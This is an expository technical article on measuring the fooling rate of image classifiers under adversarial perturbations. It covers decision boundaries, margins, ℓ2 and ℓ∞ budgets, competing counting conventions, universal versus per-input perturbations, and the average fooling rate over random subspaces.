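# The fooling rate of image classifiers: definitions, averages over random subspaces, and estimation

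## Classifiers, perturbations and the distance to the decision boundary

The fooling rate of an image classifier is the fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes when an attacker adds a perturbation of limited size. It measures how easily small, deliberate changes can mislead a classifier that otherwise labels images well. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) gives nearly the same definition, as a percentage of images.

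Interest in the quantity goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter the label given by an accurate neural network. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named such images adversarial examples, and the added change is an adversarial perturbation. On MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, perturbations computed for a particular network made it misclassify every image, while random noise about sixteen times as large, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, made it misclassify only about half.

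### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. An MNIST digit has 28 rows of 28 pixels with one brightness value each, so d = 784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. The values usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The list is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point.

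The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each label k and picks the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score f(x) is enough, and the classifier picks one label if f(x) is positive and the other if it is not. When there are more labels, each pair i and j can be treated as a two-label case with f(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

This rule divides the space of all possible images into decision regions, sets of inputs to which the classifier gives the same label. Two regions meet where their scores tie, and these points form the decision boundary. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes the boundary as a surface of dimension d − 1. It would be a curve if images had two pixels and an ordinary surface if they had three. The boundary is curved for neural networks but flat for a linear classifier, whose score is a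 weighted sum of pixel values minus a constant, f(x) = w·x − b.

An adversarial perturbation of x is a vector r such that x and x + r lie in different regions, and the length of the shortest such r is the distance from x to the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues also required x + r to be a legitimate image, with every value between 0 and 1. Theoretical work can drop that requirement for simplicity, as *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) does.

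### Two ways to measure a perturbation

The shortest perturbation depends on how length is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. For r = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04.

The difference between the two norms is minor for three pixels but can be large for many, because the ℓ2 norm accumulates over pixels and the ℓ∞ norm does not. If every value of an MNIST image shifts by 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.01 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.28. The same shift in a 224 by 224 colour photograph has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. The ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ∞ norm.

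The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the colour photograph, changes each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

### The gradient and the margin

The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is the vector of d slopes, one per input value: its i-th entry is the rate at which the score rises as xᵢ rises. For a small step r,

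f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r,

where the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a linear classifier the gradient is w at every point and the formula is exact.

Suppose the boundary is flat and f(x) is positive. Among all steps of ℓ2 length ε, the one in the direction −w lowers the score most, by ε‖w‖. The smallest ε that brings the score to zero is therefore f(x)/‖w‖, which is the distance from x to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest perturbation as r = −f(x)w/‖w‖², which moves x at a right angle to the boundary, to the nearest point on it.

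For example, let x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) be an image of three pixels, with w = (2, 1, 2) and b = 3. The score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 1.2 − 3 = 0.3 and the length of w is 3, so the distance from x to the boundary is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary darkens the outer pixels by about 0.067 each and the middle one by about 0.033.

The margin at x is f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. Dohmatob and colleagues define it for any differentiable score f wherever the gradient is not zero. For the linear classifier, it equals the ℓ2 distance just computed. The raw score f(x) does not measure distance, since multiplying f by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any label. Dividing by the gradient's norm removes that arbitrary scale.

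Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best attack changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the toy example, that sum is 5 and the boundary is 0.06 away. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average absolute value m and the input has dimension d, the score changes by εmd, which grows in proportion to d while the change to each pixel stays at ε. They tested the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

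With more than two labels, each rival label has its own margin, which is the winning score's lead over the rival's score divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these margins, which need not belong to the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 2, its margin is 0.5, but a third label that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 10 has a margin of only 0.2.

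### Movement confined to a subspace

The attacker described so far could move an image in any direction, but many practical attacks search far fewer directions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a 2019 attack that altered as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 values in a photograph and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

A subspace V is the set of all displacements that one can build by combining a few chosen directions, and its dimension, k, is the number of independent directions. In three dimensions, a subspace with k = 1 is a line through the origin and one with k = 2 is a plane through it. The projection of a vector onto V, written Π_V, is the part of the vector that lies in V. If V is the floor of a room and the sun is directly overhead, the projection of a stick held above the floor is its shadow. The shadow is as long as the stick when the stick is parallel to the floor, shorter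 when it is tilted, and a dot when it is upright.

The projection matters because a displacement v inside V interacts only with the gradient's shadow. The remainder of w is perpendicular to everything in V, so w·v = (Π_V w)·v. The shortest route to a flat boundary within V therefore has length f(x)/‖Π_V w‖. Call the length of the shadow of the unit vector w/‖w‖ the alignment, a number between 0 and 1; then the route is the margin divided by the alignment. If the attacker of the toy image may touch only the first two pixels, the shadow of (2, 1, 2) is (2, 1, 0), the alignment is about 0.745 and the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.134. (How large the alignment tends to be when V is random is the subject of a later section.)

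When the alignment is zero, the displacement is perpendicular to w and the score does not change. For example, brightening the first toy pixel by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the score and darkening the third by 0.2 subtracts 0.4, so the score stays at 0.3. Every such displacement runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to it, however large the budget.

### Curved boundaries

For a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the margin only estimates the distance to the decision boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues bound the error by assuming that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The linear prediction of the score after a step of length s is then off by at most Ls²/2. This bound is small for short steps and quadruples when the step length doubles.

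One of their examples, a classifier whose boundary is a sphere, shows that the margin can underestimate or overestimate the true distance to the boundary. The sphere has radius 1, and f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2, which is positive outside the sphere and has gradient x. At a point 1.1 from the centre, the margin is 0.095 and the true distance is 0.1. At a point 2 from the centre, the margin is 0.75 and the true distance is 1. If the sign of f is reversed, a point inside the sphere, 0.5 from the centre, also has a margin of 0.75, but its true distance is only 0.5.

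Part of this error comes from the choice of score, not the shape of the boundary. The function ‖x‖ − 1 has the same regions as the score above, but its gradient has length 1 and its margin equals the true distance at every point outside the sphere. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, under a mild condition on the regions, any two-label classifier has a score of this kind. Networks do not have one by default, and a poor choice of score can make the margin very inaccurate. For example, if a linear score is 6 at some point and its gradient has length 1, the boundary is 6 away. Converting the score to a probability with the sigmoid (0.9975) and subtracting one half gives a margin of about 202, because the probability curve is almost flat there. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore take f to be the raw score.

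Whether movement perpendicular to the gradient can reach the boundary also depends on the shape of f. If f is convex, as it is for the point outside the sphere, such movement never reaches it. But from the point inside the sphere, halfway between the centre and the surface, a perpendicular step of 0.87 crosses the boundary.

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of two small networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 images. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions and markedly curved in a few. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues used newer networks and a corrected method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found notably more curvature along the directions in which the boundary is closest than along random ones, which suggests that the flat approximation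 is least reliable in the directions an attacker would prefer. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, flattened the boundary and moved it further from the images. For a network with ordinary training, they found about 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations of an image that reached the boundary before the changes became noticeable to the eye.

The gradient argument has been proved in at least one nonlinear case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights. It shows that, with high probability, the score at x is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. Moving downhill for that distance lowers a positive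 score by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which flips the label because the score was at most a. For typical inputs the distance is of order ‖x‖/√d, a tiny fraction of the image's length. The theorem covers untrained networks with smooth activations, so it does not by itself establish anything about trained classifiers.

Nobody has a formula for the exact distance in trained networks, so researchers search for it. DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the boundary as flat, steps to where the boundary would then be, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Its designers acknowledge that it may miss the shortest perturbation. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise some nearby point on the boundary would be closer, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool's output often fails to do so. A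 successful attack proves that the boundary is no further away than the length of the perturbation it returns, but, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes explicit, it gives only this upper bound.

### From distances to a single number

Each image has its own distance to the boundary, so comparing two classifiers, or checking whether a new training method helped, requires a summary of thousands of distances. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each distance by the length of its image and averaged the results. But classifiers with the same average can differ in how many images an attacker can fool. For example, a classifier with every image at distance 1 has the same mean as one with half its images at distance 0.1 and half at 1.9, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool none of the images in the first case and half in the second. The fooling rate is the fraction of images that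 can be fooled within a given budget, so the budget must be reported with it. The norm must be reported too, because at a budget of 0.08 the toy image can be fooled under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. The rate also depends on which perturbations the attacker may use. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, an attacker can fool the toy image if allowed to change all three pixels, but not if limited to the first two. The rate would differ again if a single perturbation had to serve for every image. Finally, whoever reports the rate must say which set of images it was computed on and whether that set includes images the classifier already got wrong.

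## What counts as a fooled input, and who chooses the perturbation

Two research groups can run the same attack on the same classifier and images and publish different fooling rates, because they count different events and divide by different totals. Let h(x) be the label that the classifier gives to an input x, y(x) the true label, and x′ the input after the attack. Some authors count x as fooled when h(x′) differs from h(x), and others when h(x′) differs from y(x).

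### Four ways to count

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single vector v that changes the label of most images when added to them. For m images, their fooling rate is

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ + v) ≠ h(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. True labels do not enter the formula. An image that the classifier already had wrong counts as fooled if its label changes, even if the new label happens to be the right one. This is the label-change rate, the plain sense of "fooling rate".

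Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack on systems that recognise military vehicles in radar images, in which the attacker places reflectors on and around the vehicle. They count only images that the classifier got right before the attack:

Σ 1[h(x) = y(x) and h(x′) ≠ y(x)] / Σ 1[h(x) = y(x)].

Induced-error rate is a fitting name for this. Lemeire and colleagues credit the term "fooling rate" to the universal-perturbation paper, but that paper's formula has no such condition on the unperturbed input.

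They also compute the rate for each class of vehicle separately and take the mean, which they call the average fooling rate. (In the theory of random subspaces, the same phrase refers to a mean over subspaces.) This average can differ from the pooled rate over all pictures when the classes differ in size. If an attack fools half of 900 tank pictures and all of 100 truck pictures, the pooled rate is 55% and the class average is 75%.

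Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the probability that the label is wrong after the attack,

P(h(x′) ≠ y(x)),

and said explicitly that the classifier need not have been right before it. This is simply the error rate under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues reported the same quantity for their linear model of handwritten 3s and 7s, so the 99% that they found includes whatever the model got wrong unaided.

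Dohmatob and colleagues work with two labels, positive and negative, and count moves in one direction only. If C is the negative region, their fooling rate for a subspace V is

FR(V; ε) = P(x + v ∈ C for some v in V with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, given x ∉ C).

The subspace fooling rate is the share of inputs labelled positive by the classifier that a perturbation within the subspace V can move into the negative region. It does not depend on the true labels, but the analyst decides which region to call positive, and that choice can change the rate a good deal. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of inputs positive, and an attacker can flip 70% of those but only 35% of the rest. The subspace fooling rate is then 70%, but it would be 35% if the analyst swapped the names of the two regions. The label-change rate over all inputs is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 35% = 56%.

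### One attack, three results

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 sampled images. An attack makes it mislabel 480 of those 800. Of the 200 images it had already mislabeled, the attack changes the label of 50 to another wrong one, corrects 30 by accident, and leaves the other 120 labels unchanged.

| Rate | Images counted | Divided by | Result | At zero budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
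| Label-change rate | 480 + 50 + 30 = 560 | 1,000 | 56% | 0% |
| Induced-error rate | 480 | 800 | 60% | 0% |
| Error rate under attack | 480 + 50 + 120 = 650 | 1,000 | 65% | 20% |

FR(V; ε) is missing from the table because it depends on each image's starting label. At zero budget, the fooling rate is 0% because an unperturbed input stays in its region.

The 20% in the last row is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Reporting 65% without it may lead readers to think the attack caused errors that the classifier makes without any perturbation.

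How far apart the results can lie depends on the classifier's accuracy, A. Let F be the induced-error rate and G the share of initially wrong images whose label changes, here 80 out of 200. The label-change rate is then

A·F + (1 − A)·G = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

It differs from F by (1 − A)(G − F), which cannot exceed the ordinary error rate 1 − A. A similar calculation gives the same limit on the gap between F and the error rate under attack. The five networks that Lemeire and colleagues attacked had test accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%, so the choice of formula would change their pooled results by about one percentage point at most. The choice matters much more for a weaker classifier. Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, counted label changes over all images for a network with 75% accuracy, where the two formulas could disagree by up to 25 points.

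Some authors avoid the problem by excluding images that the classifier already gets wrong. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) defines the fooling rate as a label-change rate but computes it on 10,000 correctly classified images. On such a sample, all three rows of the table give the same number.

### Labels that ought to change

All these rates share the assumption that the correct label stays the same when the attacker alters the input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with. Comparing it with h(x) detects a change of prediction. Comparing it with y(x) treats x′ as a corrupted copy of x, whose label the classifier should still recover. The third definition compares h(x′) with y(x′), the true label of the altered input. Diochnos and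 colleagues call this the error-region definition and argue for it as the default, because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it receives.

The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original input and no permitted perturbation changes the true label. If perturbations can change the true label, the definitions can disagree widely. Suppose the inputs are two bits, the right answer is 1 for 11 and 0 for the other three inputs, and the classifier is always right. An attacker who may flip one bit can change the prediction for 11, 01 and 10, but not for 00. If the four inputs are equally likely, the label-change rate is 75%. The error-region rate is 0%, because every new prediction is correct. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on larger tasks of this kind, where the answer is 1 only if every bit in some chosen set is 1, and found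 that the robustness figures sometimes differed significantly.

Classifiers are still vulnerable under the error-region definition. When inputs are n random bits, an attacker can provably raise any classifier's error-region rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits out of 10,000. Such theorems do not cover the distributions that produce images.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no true labels for perturbed images. To apply the definition, they have to assume that y(x′) = y(x). This is reasonable when a person can hardly see the perturbation, but it fails once the budget is large enough to turn every image into the same grey rectangle. A label change at that budget doesn't show whether the classifier made a mistake, so the label-change rate, though still well defined, measures sensitivity rather than error.

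### Noise, one vector for all, or one for each

The formulas so far take x′ as given. Godfrey and colleagues note that their probability depends on the algorithm that generates x′, and the same is true of every rate computed from a particular attack. FR(V; ε), by contrast, refers to the best that any attacker restricted to V could achieve. To compare attackers in general, fix a norm and a budget ε, and for each vector v of size at most ε let F_v be the set of inputs whose label changes when v is added. P(F_v) is the fooling rate of that one vector. Three kinds of attacker then have these rates:

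- random noise, drawn without looking at the input: the average of P(F_v) over the random choice of v;
- the best universal perturbation: the largest P(F_v) over all v (strictly the supremum, if no single v attains it);
- the best perturbation per input: P(⋃ F_v), the share of inputs that lie in at least one of the sets F_v.

The fooling rate of random noise is at most that of the best universal perturbation, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The best universal perturbation fools no more inputs than an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input, because every F_v is contained in the union of all these sets.

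The second inequality holds because a universal perturbation must be a single vector that changes the label of most inputs, while an attacker who tailors each perturbation can use a different vector for each input. This attacker could use a universal perturbation every time, but being able to fool most inputs with tailored vectors does not guarantee that any one vector fools most of them. Suppose there are three images and four permitted vectors. Three of the vectors each fool exactly one image, a different one for each vector, and the fourth fools none. Picking among the four at random gives a fooling rate of 25%, the best single vector reaches 33%, and choosing a vector for each image reaches 100%.

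The ordering holds only if the attackers share a budget and a way of counting fooled inputs. Gaussian noise, for example, has no maximum length, so an occasional long draw can fool an input that an attacker with a strict limit cannot. The ordering also applies only to the best possible perturbations. A poor search for a separate perturbation for each image could fool fewer inputs than a good universal perturbation.

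In experiments, optimised perturbations are often much more effective than random ones. Radji's random vector had to be five times as long as his universal perturbation to fool the same 40% of images. Reflectors placed at random fooled the radar classifier of Lemeire and colleagues 7.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% for optimised ones.

Those optimised reflectors are an intermediate case, in which the attacker chooses one perturbation for each class. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) does the same for MNIST, with separate vectors for the digits 1, 4 and 9. By the argument above, the best perturbations chosen per class fool at least as many inputs as the best single vector for all classes, and at most as many as the best perturbations chosen per image. The fooling rate of a "universal" perturbation of this kind is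 therefore not comparable with that of a vector that must work on all classes.

### The rate as a share of distances

If the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input, the fooling rate at ε is the share of inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) calls this share the adversarial frequency. It also defines adversarial severity, which measures how far away the adversarial examples lie for the inputs that the attacker can fool within ε. The name "severity" is confusing because a small value means that tiny changes are enough to fool the classifier, which makes it less robust.

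Severity can distinguish classifiers that have the same frequency. If an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool 30% of inputs on each of two classifiers, but needs an average distance of 0.4 on the first and 0.05 on the second, the second is less robust. The 2016 paper nevertheless argues that frequency is usually more important, because a classifier with a low frequency withstands the attack on most inputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the argument and uses severity to break ties. This is sensible if the budget ε has a meaning, such as the largest change that people would overlook, but an arbitrary ε makes the frequency arbitrary too. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) raises this dependence on ε and describes severity as the expected distance over all inputs, with no budget,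 so severity also has two definitions.

### A line is not a single vector

Dohmatob and colleagues describe the case k = 1, in which the attacker may use only one dimension, as the case of universal perturbations. The two are close but not identical. When V is the line through v, the definition of FR(V; ε) allows a different multiple of v for each input, including −v, so the inputs share only a direction.

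A linear classifier shows the difference between using one perturbation for all inputs and choosing one for each input. Let f(x) = w·x − b with ‖w‖ = 1, so that the score is the signed distance to the boundary. Take four inputs with scores 0.2, 0.6, −0.3 and −0.5, and allow perturbations of norm up to 0.7. Adding −0.7w lowers every score by 0.7, which flips the sign of only the first two. Adding 0.7w flips only the other two. No single vector can fool the classifier on more than two inputs, because any vector shifts all four scores by the same amount. An attacker who can choose between 0.7w and −0.7w for each input can fool it on all four.

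*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) makes this point for two-label linear classifiers with balanced classes and distinguishes a universal vector from a universal direction. A direction v fools x if the classifier labels either x + v or x − v differently from x. Choosing the sign separately for each input can at most double the fooling rate, because the better of the two vectors v and −v alone fools at least half of the inputs that the direction fools. The balanced linear classifier reaches this limit.

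For a linear classifier, choosing the sign of the perturbation separately for each input has no advantage under FR(V; ε), because this definition counts only inputs that start on the positive side. They all need to move toward the negative side, and taking the full step of length ε never hurts. If w has a nonzero projection onto V, the best choice for every input is the vector in V of length ε that points against this projection, whatever the dimension of V. The best single vector in V therefore does as well as a separate choice for each input.

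When the boundary is not flat, the length of the perturbation also matters. Suppose inputs are points on a number line, and the classifier labels those between 0 and 1 negative and all others positive. Two positive inputs sit at 1.2 and 3. The first enters the negative region if it moves left by between 0.2 and 1.2, and the second if it moves left by between 2 and 3. With a budget of 2.5, an attacker who may choose the length for each input can fool both, but no single step works for both. In one experiment on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also let the length vary. They retrained a network on images moved along a fixed direction just far enough to change the label. A fooling rate measured that way would be a property of the whole line of perturbations in that direction rather than of a single vector.

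### Whether every flip should count the same

A label-change rate gives the same weight to confusing two dog breeds as to misreading a stop sign. Mopuri and colleagues think this makes it a weak measure, because about 12% of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the photo collection they tested on, are dogs, so an attack can look strong while mostly swapping one breed for another. They propose three measures that take the new label into account.

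FR@K is the share of images whose original label drops out of the K labels with the highest scores. At K = 1, it is the ordinary fooling rate. At K = 5, an attack succeeds only if at least five other labels overtake the original one. QI-Wup counts a flip only if the old and new labels differ enough in meaning that their Wu–Palmer similarity, a number computed from the positions of two concepts in a hierarchy, is below 0.7. QI-Vis uses visual similarity instead, measured from the network's last layer. Each label has a weight vector in that layer, and a flip counts only if the cosine of the angle between the two labels' vectors is below 0.1.

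Attacks differ widely on these measures. On four ImageNet networks, DeepFool almost always swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place. The area under its curve of FR@K against K was 0.02 for every network. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while staying within the budget, scored between 0.68 and 0.83. Universal perturbations consistently caused strong semantic confusion. On GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, one universal perturbation produced labels for 50,000 images that covered only 17% of the categories. The single-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fooled fewer images than some other attacks but did more semantic damage than DeepFool, so ranking the attacks by fooling rate alone would give a misleading order of harm.

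This is a good objection to using the fooling rate to measure harm, but a weaker one to using it to measure robustness. Mopuri and colleagues concede that all flips should count equally for measuring robustness. Their alternatives also require choices that a plain count does not. Both thresholds correspond to the 95th percentile of similarity between ImageNet categories, so a different set of categories would give different thresholds. The visual similarities are computed from the network under test, although they varied little among the four networks studied. The two measures also disagree with each other. ResNet-152 had the least confusion of meaning but the most visual confusion. In one example, DeepFool changed the predicted label from brain coral to jackfruit. This is a severe error by meaning, with a similarity of 0.46, but the two look alike, and their visual similarity, computed from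 the network's weights, is among the highest 5% of pairs.

A plain count is easier to compare across studies that use the same data, norm, budget and way of counting. It is also an upper limit on each of the three measures for the same attack and images, because none of them counts an image whose label is unchanged. If the fooling rate is low, the attack therefore rarely causes severe confusion, but a high rate can come from either mild or severe confusion.

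A mild result does not reliably indicate a mild weakness. DeepFool's low FR@K reflects where the algorithm stops, and the classifier might not keep its original label near the top if the attacker went further. Where the severity of errors matters, one could merge labels whose confusion is harmless, such as all breeds of dog, and count the inputs that an attacker can move from one merged label to another. This is still a fooling rate, with coarser labels, and other researchers can reproduce it if the list of merged labels is public.

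### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and under attack. With accuracy A and induced-error rate F, it equals A(1 − F), which is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% in the example of 1,000 images. The error rate under attack in the table is 65%, which is 3 percentage points below one minus robust accuracy because the attack corrected 30 misclassified images. An attacker who wanted only errors would have left those images unchanged, which the budget always allows. If an input counts as an error whenever *some* permitted x′ has a label other than y(x), as in the corrupted-instance definition of Diochnos and colleagues, the error rate is 68%, exactly one minus robust accuracy.

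A low fooling rate does not imply high robust accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a fooling rate of zero at any budget, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. A classifier with 95% accuracy and an induced-error rate of 60% has a robust accuracy of 38%, while one with 60% accuracy and a lower induced-error rate of 45% has a robust accuracy of only 33%. Ranking classifiers for use therefore requires either robust accuracy or both accuracy and the induced-error rate.

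The meaning of "attack success rate" is even less settled. Lemeire and colleagues use it as another name for the induced-error rate, while Godfrey and colleagues use it for the error rate under attack. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) studies backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger pattern. An attacker plants them in a network during training to make it assign one target label. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of inputs from all other classes that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. An input that moves to some third label counts as a failure, although its label has changed. An input that the network already mistook for the target class before the trigger appeared counts as a success if it stays there, so the rate can be above zero without an attack. Wang and Zhao therefore also report how much the trigger raises the probability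 of the target label.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different conventions. Wang and Zhao use the label-change rate for universal perturbations, alongside their targeted success rate. *CaptionFool* (2026), which studies attacks on image-captioning systems, restates the label-change condition when it describes universal perturbations, and *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) uses "desired fooling rate" in the same sense for software that manages mobile networks. Lemeire and colleagues count only inputs that were classified correctly before the perturbation, and they average over classes. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, reports only how often fakes pass as real, about 35% for a single universal perturbation and more for perturbations fitted to each image. Like FR(V; ε), that figure covers changes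 in only one direction, so it would not rise if the detector started to call real photographs fake.

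## The average over random subspaces

The subspace fooling rate FR(V; ε) belongs to one particular subspace V, and another V can give a completely different value. If the decision boundary is flat and V runs parallel to it, the rate is zero at every budget. If V contains the direction of the gradient, the attacker does as well as one with no restriction at all. To describe a classifier without singling out one V, Dohmatob and colleagues draw V at random and take the mean,

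E_V[FR(V; ε)],

which they call the average fooling rate.

Only the subspace V is random here, and it is drawn independently of the classifier and the images. Within each V, the attacker still uses the best perturbation for each input, whereas with random noise the perturbation itself is random. In an example worked out below, noise of a certain length fools about 6% of inputs, while the best perturbations of at most that length in a random 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space fool 67%.

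Since FR(V; ε) is already a share of inputs, the average runs over both subspaces and inputs, and the order makes no difference. One can find the share of inputs that each subspace fools and average over subspaces, or find the share of subspaces that fool each input and average over inputs. Either way, the result is the probability that a random positive input can cross the boundary within an independently drawn random subspace. Godfrey and colleagues relied on this when they drew a new subspace for every image, ran one attack inside it and took the share of successes. (They recorded errors under a specific attack, so their figure is not quite an average of FR(V; ε), but the averaging works in the same way.)

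### From a random line to the whole space

The subspace dimension k determines how much the attacker can optimise. With k = 1, V is a line in a random direction, and the attacker chooses only which way to move along it and how far. Such an attack is close to random noise. If the boundary is flat, the average fooling rate at k = 1 is exactly twice that of noise with length ε and a random direction, because half of all noise vectors move the input away from the boundary and the attacker can reverse those.

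When k = d, the only subspace is the whole space, so the average fooling rate equals the ordinary fooling rate of an unrestricted attacker. The average never decreases as k increases, because adding a random direction to a random subspace of dimension k gives a random subspace of dimension k + 1. The attacker can still use every perturbation in the smaller subspace.

Values between 1 and d matter in practice because some attackers control only part of the input. Godfrey and colleagues imagine a model with 500 input values where an attacker can change only 50, perhaps because the model combines several kinds of data and only one is exposed. A defender who doesn't know which 50 are at risk could use the average fooling rate over random sets of 50 as a first estimate.

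The average also matters for black-box attacks, which cannot see the gradient and have to query the classifier and watch how its output changes. Testing each direction takes queries, so attacks such as SimBA try only a random sample of directions. A search confined to a random subspace can succeed only if that subspace contains a fooling perturbation, so its average success rate is at most the average fooling rate for the same budget, dimension and way of counting. A high average would explain why such attacks need so few queries. It would also suggest that the weakness is inherent in the classifier, and Dohmatob and colleagues studied the average to find out whether it is.

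Either attacker can choose a subspace that works better than a typical one. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that random directions succeeded substantially more often when drawn from slowly varying image patterns than from the full space, though success fell when the allowed band of patterns became very narrow. Godfrey and colleagues therefore present random subspaces as a baseline, and note that most attacks of this type choose their subspace more carefully.

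### The exact rate for a flat boundary

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x − b, the fooling rate of any subspace has an exact formula. The distance from an input x to the boundary within V is the margin m(x) divided by the alignment a(V) = ‖Π_V w‖/‖w‖, so an attacker with budget ε can fool a positive input if and only if m(x) ≤ ε·a(V). Hence

FR(V; ε) = P(m(X) ≤ ε·a(V), given f(X) > 0).

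Dohmatob and colleagues state this as a lower bound. Equality follows from the argument above and also from their own upper bound for convex scores. They remark in an appendix that their estimate is exact in this case.

In their 2022 preprint, Dohmatob and colleagues credit the result to Chuan Guo's 2020 Cornell thesis, *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications*. Guo, who also co-wrote the preprint, studied attackers confined to uniformly random subspaces and considered two shapes of decision region, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) and spheres. In the published 2023 version, Dohmatob and colleagues specify that his half-space result assumed standard normal inputs, and they extend it to any distribution.

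The formula depends on the inputs only through their margins and on the subspace only through its alignment. Two subspaces with the same alignment therefore have the same fooling rate, even if their dimensions differ, and a line with alignment 0.5 is more useful to an attacker than a 28-dimensional subspace with alignment 0.19. Because the gradient of a linear classifier is w everywhere, a subspace has the same alignment for every input, so averaging over V requires only the distribution of a(V).

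### The alignment of a random subspace

A uniformly random subspace favours no direction, so rotating the whole space leaves the probabilities unchanged. Keeping w fixed and drawing V at random then gives the same distribution of alignments as keeping V fixed and pointing w in a random direction. Let V consist of the first k coordinates. To get a random direction, draw d independent standard normal numbers g₁, …, g_d and divide this vector by its length. The squared alignment is the part of the squared length that falls in the first k coordinates:

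a² = (g₁² + … + g_k²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

A ratio of this form has a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. This is a standard fact, and *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) contains a short proof. *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) uses it in a problem much like black-box search, to calculate how often a random subspace retains too little of a gradient. With d = 784 and k = 28, for example, the squared alignment is less than half its mean in about 1% of draws.

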